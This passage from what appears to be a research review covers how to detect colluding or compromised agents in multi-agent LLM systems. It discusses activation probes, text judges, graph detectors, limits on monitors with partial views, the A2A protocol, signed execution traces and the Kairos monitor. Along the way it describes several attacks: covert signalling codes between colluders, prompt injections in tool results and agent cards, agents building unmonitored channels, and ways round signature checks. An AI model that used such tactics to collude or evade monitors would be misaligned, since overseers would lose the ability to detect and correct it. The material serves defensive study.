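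For all four models tested, the best methods had an AUROC of 1.00 on committees in subject areas left out of the training data. Rose and colleagues then applied the same probes, without retraining, to six other kinds of work, including code review, stock recommendations and news writing. The best method's average AUROC ranged from 0.72 for GPT-OSS-20B to 0.93 for Llama 3.1 70B.

Results varied widely around these averages, depending on the task. With Qwen3-32B, taking the highest score gave an AUROC of 1.00 on code review but only 0.32 on a software deployment task, where it tended to rank honest teams as more suspicious than colluding ones. No method was best in every case, so an operator would have to pick one without knowing what the attack will look like. Detection was harder in larger teams. With eight agents, the best AUROC on the new tasks was between 0.64 and 0.74.

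A detector with a good AUROC can still miss most colluding teams when few false alarms are allowed. When the researchers allowed a false-positive rate of 1% on the new tasks, the best method for Llama 3.1 70B caught 38% of the colluding teams. There were at most 36 honest runs to test against, so a single false alarm would have exceeded 1%.

### Where a text judge did as well

The probes performed best in simulated blackjack, where one agent counts cards and signals the count to a partner through small talk, using a code the pair invented beforehand. In one game, a complaint about the weather meant the partner should sit out the next hand. The best probe method for each model had an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00.

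Rose and colleagues also had language models judge the table talk without access to activations. Each judge received 20 colluding games and 20 honest ones.

| Judge | What it had to go on | Colluding games caught | Honest games flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | No hints | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Description of the threat | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No hints | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Description of the threat | 19 | 9 |
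| Claude Sonnet 5 | Description and examples of card signalling | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Examples of committee collusion | 11 | 0 |

The messages therefore contained enough evidence for perfect detection, but only a strong judge told what to look for could use it. Rose and colleagues consider the last row the fairest comparison, because the probes were also trained only on committees, and there the probes clearly performed better. However, an operator who already expects a particular kind of signalling could do just as well without probes.

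Operators also have more room to improve an output-only detector, because they can use any model they can afford as the judge. The difference between the two judges in the table shows how much this choice matters. A probe needs access to the internals of the model the agent runs on, which rules out most hosted models unless the provider runs the probe.

### The instruction or the decision

In the committee tests, every colluder had received a secret instruction and no honest agent had. A probe could get a perfect score by detecting the instruction, whether or not the agent acted on it. Rose and colleagues varied the instruction's wording and kept it out of the final request, which was identical for all four agents. But the instruction stayed in the colluders' system prompts, which the model processes before it writes anything.

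Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested this by adding agents that receive the same instruction as the colluders but refuse it. They used the same 50 scenarios, with committees of three to eight agents running mostly on Qwen3-14B. A probe trained using Rose and colleagues' method could not tell colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46).

AcMAS had the same problem. Its code was not public, so Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt the detector from the paper. Their version flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers, and 76% of agents with private instructions to coordinate for an honest purpose, but only 19% of ordinary agents.

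Mohsin and Rahman then trained a better probe by including refusers among the honest examples, and it separated the two groups perfectly. However, each refuser's prompt contained an extra sentence saying that the refuser had decided not to take part. When they removed the instructions and private messages and had the model process the same replies again, the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. The probe had not been trained on inputs like these, which may explain part of the drop. In repeat tests with two other models and a code-review task, the AUROC fell only to between 0.75 and 0.80, so the replies alone do carry some signal that the probe can detect.

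Even simpler clues can inflate a result. One classifier told colluders from ordinary agents with an AUROC of 0.88 without using the text of their messages. Its only inputs were the length and number of an agent's messages, the agent's place in the speaking order and the size of the committee.

Detecting the instruction can still be useful, because an operator would want to know that somebody had tried to recruit the coder, even if the coder refused. But removing or "correcting" a coder that refused would punish an agent that had behaved well. Detecting the instruction from activations is also somewhat redundant, because anyone who can read a model's activations is usually running the model and could read its prompt too.

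Mohsin and Rahman found signs of the decision to collude in agents' internals. They instructed agents to collude but told them the choice was theirs, then trained a probe to distinguish those that colluded from those that refused. Both groups had the same prompt, so the probe couldn't rely on it. The probe's AUROC was 0.98 on new scenarios, and 0.73 when distinguishing colluders from refusers after the researchers removed the instruction. Training on more examples didn't make the probe better at flagging collusion.

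The strongest evidence for reading activations comes from agents whose malicious goal appears in no text. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned a copy of the model on colluders' replies, so that it pushed the worse option without being told to. Their best probe separated these agents from agents fine-tuned on honest replies with an AUROC of 0.995, against 0.81 for a classifier reading their public messages. The probe did almost as well on messages written before any colluder had argued for the bad option in public. But the probe's old threshold no longer worked, and it also flagged 21% of the honestly trained teams. The test covered only ten scenarios, and the probe may have picked up a style the model learned from the colluders' replies.

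Results are much weaker when nobody instructs or trains the agents to collude. Both teams studied a task in which two agents review each other's work but a fault keeps them from seeing enough of it, and some approve it anyway. Rose and colleagues generated their own runs, and three of their five methods did no better than chance on them, while the best had an AUROC of 0.73. Mohsin and Rahman used records released by the task's designers. Their probe also did no better than chance, but a classifier that counted words reached 0.89 because the agents discussed the scheme openly. Rose and colleagues found such discussion in only 2 of their 229 collusive episodes, and they note that some of the others may have been poor judgement rather than collusion.

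### What a fair test would hold fixed

A comparison can measure the value of access to a model's internals only if every detector judges the same runs and attacks, learns from the same examples and works at the same false-positive rate. The detectors also need the same power to act after an alarm, such as blocking one message. PsySafe's comparison doesn't meet this last condition, because the Doctor could rewrite prompts while the Police agent could only argue.

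The honest runs should include agents that look suspicious for innocent reasons, and the detectors should decide before the outcome is known. In Mohsin and Rahman's committees, a rule that checked only whether anyone had voted for the colluders' option had an AUROC of 0.99 after the vote but caught nothing before it.

Their main experiment comes closest to a fair test. It used 1,000 attempts at collusion and 1,900 honest runs, and every detector had to classify each run before the vote at a false-positive rate of 1%.

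| Detector | What it reads | Attempts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B as judge | Public messages | 10% |
| Word-frequency classifier | Public messages | 20% |
| Mistral-Small-24B as judge | Public messages | 25% |
| Word-frequency classifier | System prompts and private messages | 49% |
| Probe trained on agents' free choices | Activations | 45% |
| Probe trained with refusers as honest examples | Activations | 86% |

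Access made a large difference here, and much of the improvement didn't require activations. The same type of simple classifier caught more than twice as many attempts when it could read prompts and private messages. A language model reading the same material would probably detect instructions to collude more often than a classifier based on word counts, but the experiment didn't include one.

The public messages often contained little evidence of collusion. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the bad option before the vote. Most of these attempts failed, and they made up only 19% of the successful ones. Mohsin and Rahman estimated the most that any reader of the discussion could detect by labelling which option each message supported and training a classifier on the labels. It caught 5% of attempts. They treat this as the upper limit for text detectors, but two of their own text detectors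 caught 20% and 25%. Wording and tone must therefore contain evidence that the labels leave out, and the true limit is unknown.

Mohsin and Rahman used small models as judges in this experiment and didn't try the strongest commercial ones. Their detectors only raised alarms, so the experiment can't show whether earlier or better detection would have led to better decisions. None of these studies compares internal access with a strong text judge while keeping the response to an alarm the same. A direct test could give one strong judge the public messages, then add the prompts, then add a probe's score, and block the same kind of message whenever the judge raised an alarm.

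## How much of the conversation must a detector see?

Suppose a company requires a manager's signature on any payment above €10,000. Two agents in its accounts team each approve €6,000 for the same supplier, so the company pays €12,000 without a signature. Because each approval is under the limit, a supervisor could read one agent's prompt, messages and activations in full and find nothing wrong. A much simpler detector that compared the two approvals would catch the problem.

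A detector that sees only part of the conversation faces a limit that no amount of training can remove.

### The limit on any detector

A detector can use only the differences between harmful and benign traffic that show up in its view. The total variation distance measures the size of those differences. If an observation *x* has probability $P_h(x)$ in harmful traffic and $P_b(x)$ in benign traffic, the distance is

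$$\text{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x \left|P_h(x) - P_b(x)\right|$$

It is 0 if the two kinds of traffic look exactly alike and 1 if they have no observation in common. Suppose a detector sees only the length of each message:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign messages | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Harmful messages | 40% | 30% | 30% |

The differences are 10, 0 and 10 percentage points, and half their sum gives a distance of 0.10. The detector does best by flagging long messages, which catches 30% of the harmful messages and flags 20% of the benign ones, a gap of 10 points.

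The best possible gap always equals the distance. If the detector flags observation *x* with probability $\varphi(x)$, the gap between its true-positive rate (its recall) and its false-positive rate is

$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} = \sum_x \varphi(x)\,\big[P_h(x) - P_b(x)\big] \le \text{TV}$$

The sum is largest when the detector flags everything that is more common in harmful traffic and nothing else. It then equals the total of the positive differences, which is the total variation distance.

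At a distance of 0.05, a detector with a 5% false-positive rate can have a recall of at most 10%.

Hu and Wang (2026) apply this bound to agent monitors in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* and show that it also limits AUROC to about 0.55 at a distance of 0.05. An AUROC well above 0.5 proves that harmful and benign traffic differ in what the detector sees, but an AUROC near 0.5 may just mean that the detector is poor.

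### Harm that exists only in combination

The bound applies to one view at a time, so a different view can have a much higher limit. Imagine two agents that each send one random bit, where a run is harmful if the bits match and benign if they differ:

| | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign runs | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Harmful runs | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The first agent's bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whether or not the run is harmful. The distance for this bit alone is therefore 0, and a detector that sees only this bit can do no better than chance. The same is true of the second agent's bit. For the pair, however, the distance is 1, and a detector that flags matching bits never makes a mistake.

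Extra information can't lower the limit on a detector's performance, because the detector can ignore it, but it helps in practice only if the detector can use it. In Hu and Wang's experiments, monitors that checked one message at a time failed when each message looked ordinary on its own. Monitors that saw more also failed, unless what they saw exposed the property that made the messages harmful as a whole.

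A common shortcut is to check each message separately and raise an alarm if any check fails. Hu and Wang show that this gains little when each message contains little evidence. If each of *K* checks has a false-positive rate of α and the distance at each check is at most ε, recall over the whole run is at most *K*(α + ε). When ε is close to zero, the bound can grow only by increasing *K*α, which allows more false alarms. Ten independent checks with a 5% false-positive rate each would flag about 40% of benign runs.

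### A graph detector trained on attacks

G-Safeguard, the graph detector by Wang and colleagues, sees all the messages but not the models' internals. It runs at the end of each round of conversation.

The detector first uses a small language model to convert text into numbers. Each agent's current and earlier responses become a list of numbers called the agent's node features, and the messages on each link become the link's features.

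The graph neural network then updates each agent's features using those of the agents that write to it, a process known as message passing. In layer *l*, the features of agent *i* become

$$h_i^{(l)} = \text{COMB}\Big(h_i^{(l-1)},\ \text{AGGR}\big\{\psi\big(h_j^{(l-1)}, e_{ij}\big) : j \in \mathcal{N}(i)\big\}\Big)$$

Here ψ combines the features of a neighbour *j* with those of the link, $e_{ij}$. AGGR merges the results for all the neighbours in $\mathcal{N}(i)$, and COMB merges them with the agent's own features. In the invoice team, the first layer brings information about the planner into the coder's features. The second layer brings it into the checker's features, even though the planner never writes to the checker.

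Finally, the network converts each agent's features into a probability that the agent is under attack, and the system cuts the outgoing links of flagged agents before the next round.

Wang and colleagues trained the network on labelled conversations between GPT-4o-mini agents, then used it on teams running other models. The table shows its results with DeepSeek-V3, measured as the share of agents that gave malicious or incorrect answers to common-sense questions when attackers argued for wrong answers.

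| Team structure | Before discussion | After three rounds, no defence | After three rounds, G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 24% | 55% | 31% |
| Tree | 25% | 63% | 29% |
| Star (one agent linked to all the others) | 25% | 74% | 29% |
| Random links | 24% | 76% | 32% |

The damage depended heavily on how the agents were connected when there was no defence, but with G-Safeguard it stayed fairly close to its starting level in every structure.

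After training on teams of eight agents, the detector also worked in teams of 20 to 80, where it reduced the share of bad answers from 23–51% to 0–12%.

Wang and colleagues' tables include exceptions to their claim that G-Safeguard provided effective protection in all their scenarios. When attackers passed on malicious instructions hidden in tool results, teams running Claude 3.5 Haiku had a larger share of compromised agents with the defence than without it in all four structures. The share was 24% to 29% with the defence and 17% to 26% without it. The paper does not explain why.

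G-Safeguard also has to wait for a round of messages before it can identify an attacker. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some agents may already have accepted the false information by then.

### A graph detector trained on normal conversations

Labelled attacks are hard to obtain, and future attacks may not resemble them. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a graph detector only on normal conversations.

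BlindGuard describes each agent by the features of its own response, the average for its neighbours and the average for the whole team. A small neural network condenses these into one representation, $z_i$.

Since the training data contains no attackers, Miao and colleagues make artificial ones by adding noise to some agents' features:

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + 0.8\,\lVert x_i\rVert\,u$$

where *u* is an arrow of length 1 in a random direction. The noise is thus 80% as large as the original features. Training pulls the representations of normal agents together and pushes those of the altered agents away from them.

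When BlindGuard is in use, an agent's anomaly score is the negative of its average similarity to everyone in the team, including itself:

$$s_i = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\cos(z_i, z_j)$$

If four agents have representations that point at 0, 10, 20 and 90 degrees, their scores are −0.73, −0.79, −0.82 and −0.38. The fourth agent has the highest score, so the system would cut its links first. But the scores would be the same if the fourth agent were the only honest one and the other three were attackers who agreed with each other.

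Miao and colleagues compared BlindGuard with G-Safeguard on attacks that planted false material in agents' memories. The table gives the range of AUROC over four team structures.

| G-Safeguard's training | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled memory attacks | 0.94–0.96 | 0.73–0.76 |
| Labelled prompt injections only | 0.60–0.64 | 0.73–0.79 |

Labels helped a lot when the attack was familiar, but much less when it was new. BlindGuard was less accurate than G-Safeguard when G-Safeguard was well prepared for the attack, and much more accurate when it was badly prepared. The better choice of detector depends on how well an operator can predict the attacks.

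In these tests there were always three attackers, and BlindGuard always flagged exactly three agents. Miao and colleagues also tried a fixed threshold, which doesn't require knowing the number of attackers. This worked about as well in five of eight settings, but in the other three, attacks succeeded 5 to 6 percentage points more often.

BlindGuard's mistakes follow from its method. In one conversation, the agents had to estimate the chance that a pupil would need to hand in his homework. BlindGuard missed some malicious agents that stayed on topic and added plausible complications, such as the teacher's mood. It also flagged some honest agents because they set out their calculations unusually.

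A detector's mistake sometimes helped the team. In one star-shaped team, BlindGuard wrongly flagged the honest agent at the centre. Cutting that agent's links stopped the false answer from spreading, because the other agents had no direct links to each other. A low attack success rate therefore does not prove that the detector found the attackers.

### How much the links contribute

Neither set of results shows that a detector needs a graph. Miao and colleagues tested an untrained version of BlindGuard that had no information about links and compared the raw features of the agents' responses using the same score as the full system. On memory attacks, this version had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.75, only slightly below the full system's 0.73 to 0.76. On prompt injection, the full system did better in three team structures, by 7 to 20 points, and slightly worse in the fourth. Comparing each agent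 with the rest of the team evidently accounts for much of BlindGuard's performance, and that comparison requires everyone's messages but not a record of who sent them to whom.

*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 detectors on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. Teams of agents worked through simulated escape rooms, in which each puzzle required several steps and some puzzles depended on others. The detectors had to find the steps that agents got wrong.

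With full labels, G-Safeguard had an AUROC of 0.83. XGBoost (0.88) and random forest (0.86), two standard methods that combine many decision trees and use no graph, did better. When the detectors learned from normal steps only, the best graph method scored 0.70 and another scored 0.42, which is worse than guessing. Ma and colleagues conclude that modelling the graph doesn't always help.

These mistakes were unintentional, so the ranking might be different for attacks. The hardest mistakes to detect were wrong choices about which puzzle to tackle next, with an average AUROC of 0.51 over all methods. To recognise such a mistake, a detector has to know how the puzzles depend on one another. Mistakes in solving a single mathematics or coding clue were easier to detect, with an average AUROC of 0.64.

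The attacks on G-Safeguard and BlindGuard also differ from the matching bits because the attackers mostly argued for a wrong answer or repeated a planted falsehood, so their individual messages contained evidence against them. The tests show that detectors with a wide view can find such agents, but not that they would find harm that exists only in the combination of messages.

BlindGuard's score could even make the benign pair look more suspicious than the harmful one. Suppose it compared the two bits directly, representing 0 and 1 as opposite vectors. Both agents would score −1 if their bits matched, which is the harmful case, and 0 if they differed, with higher scores being more suspicious. The ranking is reversed because BlindGuard looks for agents that stand out, while the harm here comes from the agents being alike.

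### Which detectors have the wider view

A central output-only detector can compare messages that no single peer receives. If each accounts agent's detector reads only the messages sent to that agent, neither detector can add up the two payments. This disadvantage comes from seeing only some of the messages, not from running inside an agent. SentinelNet gives every peer the full transcript, so its lead over G-Safeguard doesn't show that a peer's detector would work with only part of it.

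A supervisor that reads prompts can miss the same harm. PsySafe's Doctor examines one agent's prompt and questionnaire answers at a time, and both accounts agents could have harmless prompts. Reading the two prompts together might not help either, because the harm depends on which payments the agents approve during the task, and that information may not be in any prompt. The supervisor would also need to read the agents' messages.

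Yang and colleagues suggest testing whether a harm depends on the interaction between agents by removing the relevant link or shared memory and running the task again. If the harm is unchanged, one agent was probably causing it alone, and a detector that sees only part of the conversation has some chance of catching it. If the harm disappears, it may have required the agents' combined behavior, or the interaction may have spread one agent's bad influence to the others.

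A central monitor may not see the whole conversation. In the committees that Mohsin and Rahman studied, two or more colluders shared a private channel that neither the monitor nor the other agents could see. Agents may also create such channels themselves. Rose and colleagues cite a recent security incident in which agents confined to separate sandboxes built unmonitored communication channels and used them to coordinate attacks on outside parties.

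### Can peers pool what they know?

Peers could recover the joint view by sending one another all their messages, but this would reduce their privacy. They could reveal less by exchanging summaries instead. This can work only if the summaries preserve the facts that matter in combination.

If each peer in the bits example reported only how likely it thinks harm is, both would always report 50%, and the two reports together would be as useless as either one alone. If they shared the bits instead, they would have the answer. Similarly, two reports that a payment "looks fine" would not help the accounts team, but a shared list of suppliers and amounts would reveal the €12,000. The peers could still keep their prompts and the rest of their conversations private.

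Pooled suspicion scores, like those from Rose and colleagues' probes, are more useful when every colluding agent leaves a little evidence. A score can be expressed as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the score is if the agent is colluding than if it is honest. If the scores are independent, the ratio for a group is the product of its members' ratios.

Suppose four agents have ratios of 3, 3, 0.5 and 0.5. No agent is very suspicious alone, but the first two ratios multiply to 9. One rule takes the highest product among all possible groups, which is 9 here. Another takes the average over all 11 groups of two or more agents, which is about 2.5. Pooling scores this way can combine weak evidence, but it can't recover a relationship that the scores left out. In the example with the bits, every agent's ratio is 1, so every product is 1 and neither rule detects anything.

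Rose and colleagues think that probably no rule is best in every case, because the best choice would depend on how many agents are colluding and how strong each one's signal is. The number of possible colluding groups also grows quickly, from 11 in a team of four to 247 in a team of eight and more than a million in a team of 20.

Their experiments used activation probes and don't test whether peers could do as well by exchanging summaries of text. Peers would have to decide what to report before they knew what kind of harm to look for. Agents handling accounts would share supplier names and amounts only if somebody had already thought to check for split payments, and a malicious agent could leave its own payment off the list.

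## Who can be given access when agents belong to different owners?

A defender's access depends first on who owns and runs the agents. Within one company, a manager can order every team to contribute to a shared list of suppliers and amounts. No one has that authority over several companies, so a list shared between them is only as complete as the owners allow.

| | One organisation, open-weight models | One organisation, hosted models | Several owners |
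|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | All | All | Only those its own agent sends or receives |
| System prompts | All | All those it wrote | Its own agent's |
| Reasoning | Everything the model writes | Often a summary or nothing | At most its own agent's |
| Activations | All | None | Its own agent's, if it runs an open-weight model |
| Logs | Whatever it chooses to record | Its own, but not the provider's | Its own, plus whatever the others agree to share |

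An organisation that runs open-weight models on its own machines can use any of the defences described so far, including activation detectors such as AcMAS.

An organisation that uses hosted models still writes the system prompts and passes messages between the agents, so it can run PsySafe's Doctor or PropGuard. It can't see the activations because the provider runs the model. Providers often withhold the model's raw reasoning too and return only a summary or the answer. A judge that reads a summary may miss the one sentence that would have shown the agent was misbehaving. A customer that rents a finished agent rather than a model usually can't see the system prompt either.

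When agents belong to different companies, each company can inspect only its own. Laws and colleagues warn that trust scores based on a model's attention may be unavailable in decentralised systems. A company that runs an open-weight model could still use these scores to judge the messages its agent receives.

### What the A2A protocol reveals

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard that lets agents from different owners delegate work to one another. Google published it in April 2025, and more than 150 organisations support it, according to the developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026).

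"Opaque execution" is one of the guiding principles in the A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*. Agents work together without having to share their internal thoughts, plans or tools. The agent that requests work, called the client, deals with four kinds of object:

- an agent card, which describes the other agent's identity, skills and address
- a task, with an identifier and a status such as "working" or "completed"
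- messages, which carry instructions, questions and progress reports
- artifacts, which are the finished results

Suppose a furniture shop's agent asks a freight company's agent for a shipping quote. The shop receives progress reports and the quote, but it doesn't learn which model produced the quote, what instructions the model had, or whether the freight agent passed part of the job to someone else.

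Even the record of the shop's own exchange may have gaps. The remote agent decides which messages to keep in a task's history, and clients must not rely on finding important information there unless the two sides have separately agreed on it. A detector that used this history would depend on a record controlled by the agent it was checking, so the shop should keep its own copies of the messages.

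The agent card is also weak evidence, because its owner writes it and a malicious owner can put prompt injections in the description. In the second part of the guide, Ghumare explains that a digital signature can prove nobody has altered a card, but the client must still decide whether to trust the organisation that signed it. Unreliable cards are a problem for detectors like AgentXposed, which may start from an agent's public role description when judging its behaviour.

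Logs are also hard to match because a request may pass through several agents and tools that each keep separate logs. An older page, the A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents*, recommends that both sides pass along common trace identifiers. The identifiers help owners match their logs but don't require anyone to share those logs.

Engineers at the data company Eon ran into a related problem after moving three specialist agents behind A2A. They report in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* that the protocol didn't carry enough information about where an answer came from for a second person to check it. They would still choose A2A.

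Owners can agree to share more. An A2A agent card can list protocol extensions and mark them as required, so a group of companies could in principle insist that every participant contribute to a common record.

### Passing a task from owner to owner

Laws and colleagues designed a common record for systems in which each agent does the part of the task it can handle, then chooses another agent to receive the rest. These systems have no coordinator or overall plan, so nobody knows at the start which agents will take part.

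The researchers attacked AgentNet, an existing system of this type, to see how much damage one malicious agent could do. Teams of four agents worked on HiddenBench, a benchmark that splits the facts needed for each task among the agents so that none can solve it alone. For each attack, they ran 20 tasks five times, picking the attacker at random.

Without an attacker, teams running gpt-6.1-sol solved 91% of the tasks, while teams running the smaller Qwen3.8-27B-FP8 solved 38%. With an attacker present, the task reached the attacker in 63% to 74% of the gpt-6.1-sol runs. If the attacker then returned a wrong answer, the attack always succeeded. Passing a false intermediate result to the next agent worked less often, spoiling 46% of the answers that gpt-6.1-sol teams had otherwise got right and 86% of those from Qwen teams.

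Other attacks wasted resources. In one, the attacker rewrote the task to make itself the coordinator, so that all work had to pass through it. This raised the average number of hops in gpt-6.1-sol teams from about 3 to about 36.

### A signed record with three hops

The proposed defence, called a verified execution trace, uses two standard cryptographic tools. A hash function turns a message into a short fingerprint that changes if even a small part of the message changes. A digital signature shows who sent a message, because only the holder of a private key can make it. Anyone with the matching public key can check it.

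In step *i*, agent $A_i$ writes the message

$$m_i = \big(\text{ID},\ t_i,\ i,\ D,\ A_i,\ A_{i+1},\ Q_c,\ Q_r,\ \mathcal{P},\ H(m_{i-1})\big)$$

and signs its hash:

$$\sigma_i = \text{Sign}_{A_i}\big(H(m_i)\big)$$

The message contains the task's identifier, the time $t_i$, the step number, the deadline *D*, the sender and the receiver. It also contains the work the agent has finished, $Q_c$, the work that remains, $Q_r$, and the user's list of permitted agents, $\mathcal{P}$. It ends with the hash of the previous message, which links the two messages.

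Suppose the furniture shop wants to know the full cost of importing 200 chairs. The task passes through agents belonging to a wholesaler, a freight company and a customs adviser. (Real hashes are much longer than those in the table.)

| Message | From and to | Work finished | Work remaining | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $m_0$ | Shop to wholesaler | None | Find the full cost | None | 3f9 |
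| $m_1$ | Wholesaler to freight company | Chairs: €20,000 | Freight and duty | 3f9 | a27 |
| $m_2$ | Freight company to customs adviser | Freight: €4,000 | Duty | a27 | d51 |
| $m_3$ | Customs adviser to shop | Duty: €1,200; total: €25,200 | None | d51 | 8c0 |

The shop starts the record by signing $m_0$. Each agent adds its own signed message and sends the whole record to the next agent. At the end, the shop receives all four messages.

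If the customs agent changed the freight cost in $m_2$ to €9,000, the hash would no longer be d51 and the freight agent's signature would no longer be valid. The customs agent couldn't make a new signature without the freight company's private key. It also couldn't leave out $m_2$ and link its own message to $m_1$, because the wholesaler addressed $m_1$ to the freight agent.

However, the freight agent could itself quote €9,000, and every signature would still be valid. The record would prove who gave the price, but not that the agent quoted it honestly. Laws and colleagues describe the trace as covering every action in the system, but it contains only what agents report to one another, so an agent's tool calls and private reasoning don't appear unless the agent includes them.

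### What the next agent checks

Before starting work, the customs agent checks the record it has received:

- **Signatures.** The freight agent's signature must be valid. In the stricter of two modes, the customs agent also checks every earlier signature and hash.
- **Identities.** The message must come from the freight agent, name the customs agent as its receiver, and involve only agents on the shop's list.
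- **Task.** The shop must have signed the original request, and nobody may have changed the identifier, deadline or list.
- **Time and order.** The deadline must not have passed, the timestamp must be plausible, and the step number must match the message's place in the record.
- **Repetition.** The customs agent must not have accepted this step of this task before.

If any check fails, the customs agent rejects the message. This part of the defence works during the task and needs no central authority, but it reduces privacy because each agent sees all the earlier steps.

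### What the auditor checks

After the task, an auditor repeats the cryptographic checks on the complete record. The auditor confirms that the receiver of each message sent the next one and that the final result went to the shop.

The auditor can also ask the agents for their copies of the record and compare them. If the freight agent signed two different versions of $m_2$ and sent them to different agents, the two signatures prove it cheated. The protocol can't prevent this, but the auditor will detect it if an honest agent or the user received either version and the auditor obtains both.

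A broken rule can't always be traced to one agent. If the customs agent reports an invalid signature from the freight agent, the auditor can't tell whether the freight agent sent a bad message or the customs agent is lying, so it blames both. It also blames both if the task disappears after $m_2$. Under the protocol's assumptions, at least one of the two must be malicious, but the other may be innocent. Laws and colleagues suggest that a reputation system could tell them apart over time, because the malicious agent would keep appearing in failed exchanges.

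A language model then checks for attacks that break no rule, such as an inflated freight quote. Its input includes the task each agent received, the part it kept, its result and the work it passed on, along with the number of hops and the total time. The prompt lists three possible aims of an attack: causing a wrong answer, increasing time or cost, and obtaining confidential information unrelated to the task. It also states that agents normally share facts needed for the task.

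### The 98% result and its conditions

Laws and colleagues tested the auditor on records from their attack experiments. The table covers seven of the 13 attacks, all on teams running gpt-6.1-sol. Each of the first five damage figures is the share of otherwise correct answers that became wrong when the task reached the attacker.

| Attack | Damage without the defence | Attacker among those blamed | Agents blamed |
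|---|---|---|---|
| Return a wrong answer | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Tell another agent to return a wrong answer | 86% | 99% | 1 |
| Pass on a false intermediate result | 46% | 83% | 1 |
| Edit the record of finished work | 43% | 100% | 2 |
| Rewrite the user's task | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| Send work to the least capable agent | 3.7 times the input tokens | 92% | 1 |
| Pad the task with extra text | 7.7 times the input tokens | 100% | 2 |

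Averaged over all 13 attacks, the agents the auditor blamed included the attacker 98% of the time. Precision was only 83%, because the cryptographic checks that caught four of the attacks always implicated two agents. The language model handled the other nine and named the right agent 97% of the time on average. It did worst on false intermediate results, the category that includes the inflated freight quote.

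The cryptography added only milliseconds and the language model's audit added 3.3 seconds on average, compared with about 45 seconds for a typical task with gpt-6.1-sol.

The language model had a considerable advantage, though, because its prompt specified that exactly one agent was an adversary and required it to name one. With four agents, a random guess would be right at least a quarter of the time.

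The 98% therefore doesn't measure how often the auditor would raise false alarms on ordinary traffic. Laws and colleagues defend this prompt by arguing that users would call the auditor only when they suspected something. But a wrong answer is a poor reason for suspicion, since gpt-6.1-sol teams got 9% of the tasks wrong with no attacker present.

Suppose attackers spoil 10 of 1,000 tasks, and honest teams get 9% of the other 990 wrong. The user calls the auditor after every wrong answer, about 99 times. Even if the auditor identifies all 10 attackers, it also accuses an honest agent in the other 89 cases, so about 90% of its accusations are false.

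The cryptographic checks don't have this problem. The protocol assumes that the network delivers messages reliably. Under that assumption, the checks pass when agents are honest, so a failure is evidence of wrongdoing. If the network lost or altered messages, the checks could fail without an attacker.

The protocol also assumes that the user is honest, the auditor is trustworthy, public keys belong to the right agents, and malicious agents do not work together. The last assumption would fail if, for example, one dishonest company owned both the freight agent and the customs agent. The customs agent could then approve an inflated quote it should have questioned.

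The attackers also did not try to get around the protocol, because their attacks were recorded on the undefended system. When an attacker added text to the user's original task, it broke the user's signature and was easy to catch. It could instead have put the extra text in its own description of the remaining work, which it can write freely. The cryptographic checks would then have passed, and the language model would have had to detect the problem.

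In a comparison on seven attacks, the language model identified 64% of attackers with an existing prompt for finding honest mistakes and 96% with the prompt about an adversary with three possible aims. Adding descriptions of the specific attacks raised this only to 97%. Laws and colleagues conclude that most of the evidence is already in the record once it has a clear structure. But with the weaker prompt, the model received the same structured record except for the hop count and duration, so the improvement from 64% to 96% must have come from the instructions and those two figures.

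### Independent work, central judgement

In this mixed design, the agents' owners work independently and keep their prompts and models hidden, and receiving agents do some of the checking. But one auditor makes the final judgement, and all the owners have to trust it.

The split has advantages for companies that don't trust one another. The auditor needs no power over the agents while they work, so a faulty auditor can't rewrite their prompts. Any user with the record and the public keys can repeat the cryptographic checks and easily dispute that half of the judgement. The other half depends on a language model's evaluation, and two parties using different models or prompts might reach different conclusions.

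A disadvantage is that if the freight agent inflates its quote, the shop may already have paid by the time the auditor finds out.

### Kairos puts the monitor around the agent

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that can act before harm occurs and needs no access to the agent's internals. The agent runs unmodified inside a small virtual machine, and its file changes and network requests have to pass through the monitor, whether they come from a tool or from a script the agent wrote.

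The operator writes a policy that says which sources are trustworthy, which data is sensitive and who may receive it. The policy releases or refuses an action outright if it can. If the case is unclear, Kairos tries to hold the action while the agent continues working. A language model or a person later makes the decision, with more evidence available. (If the agent needs an immediate reply, such as the contents of a web page, the decision can't wait.)

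In one example, a web guide tells a coding agent to install a script that will run whenever the agent commits its work. Such scripts are often harmless. Kairos saves the script in a temporary copy of the project and lets the agent continue. When the script later runs and tries to send out a private key, the policy blocks the request and the language model rejects the script, which never reaches the real project.

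Hempel and colleagues tested this approach on prompt injections:

| Benchmark | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Kairos |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, a standard test | 47.0% | 2.7% |
| AgentDyn, with open-ended tasks | 37.8% | 1.7% |
| AutoDojo, which rewrites attacks that fail | 52.4% | 8.8% |

On AgentDojo without attacks, agents completed 85.1% of their tasks with Kairos and 82.7% without it. Completion fell to 42.7% when the researchers refused every unclear action instead of holding it for a later decision, so the delay preserved much of the agents' usefulness. But on open-ended tasks under attack, Kairos reduced completion from 55.5% to 37.1%. Later steps in those tasks often depended on an action that Kairos was holding.

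These tests used single agents with simulated tools, and an adapter replaced the virtual machine's boundary. They don't show how Kairos would perform in a team of real agents.

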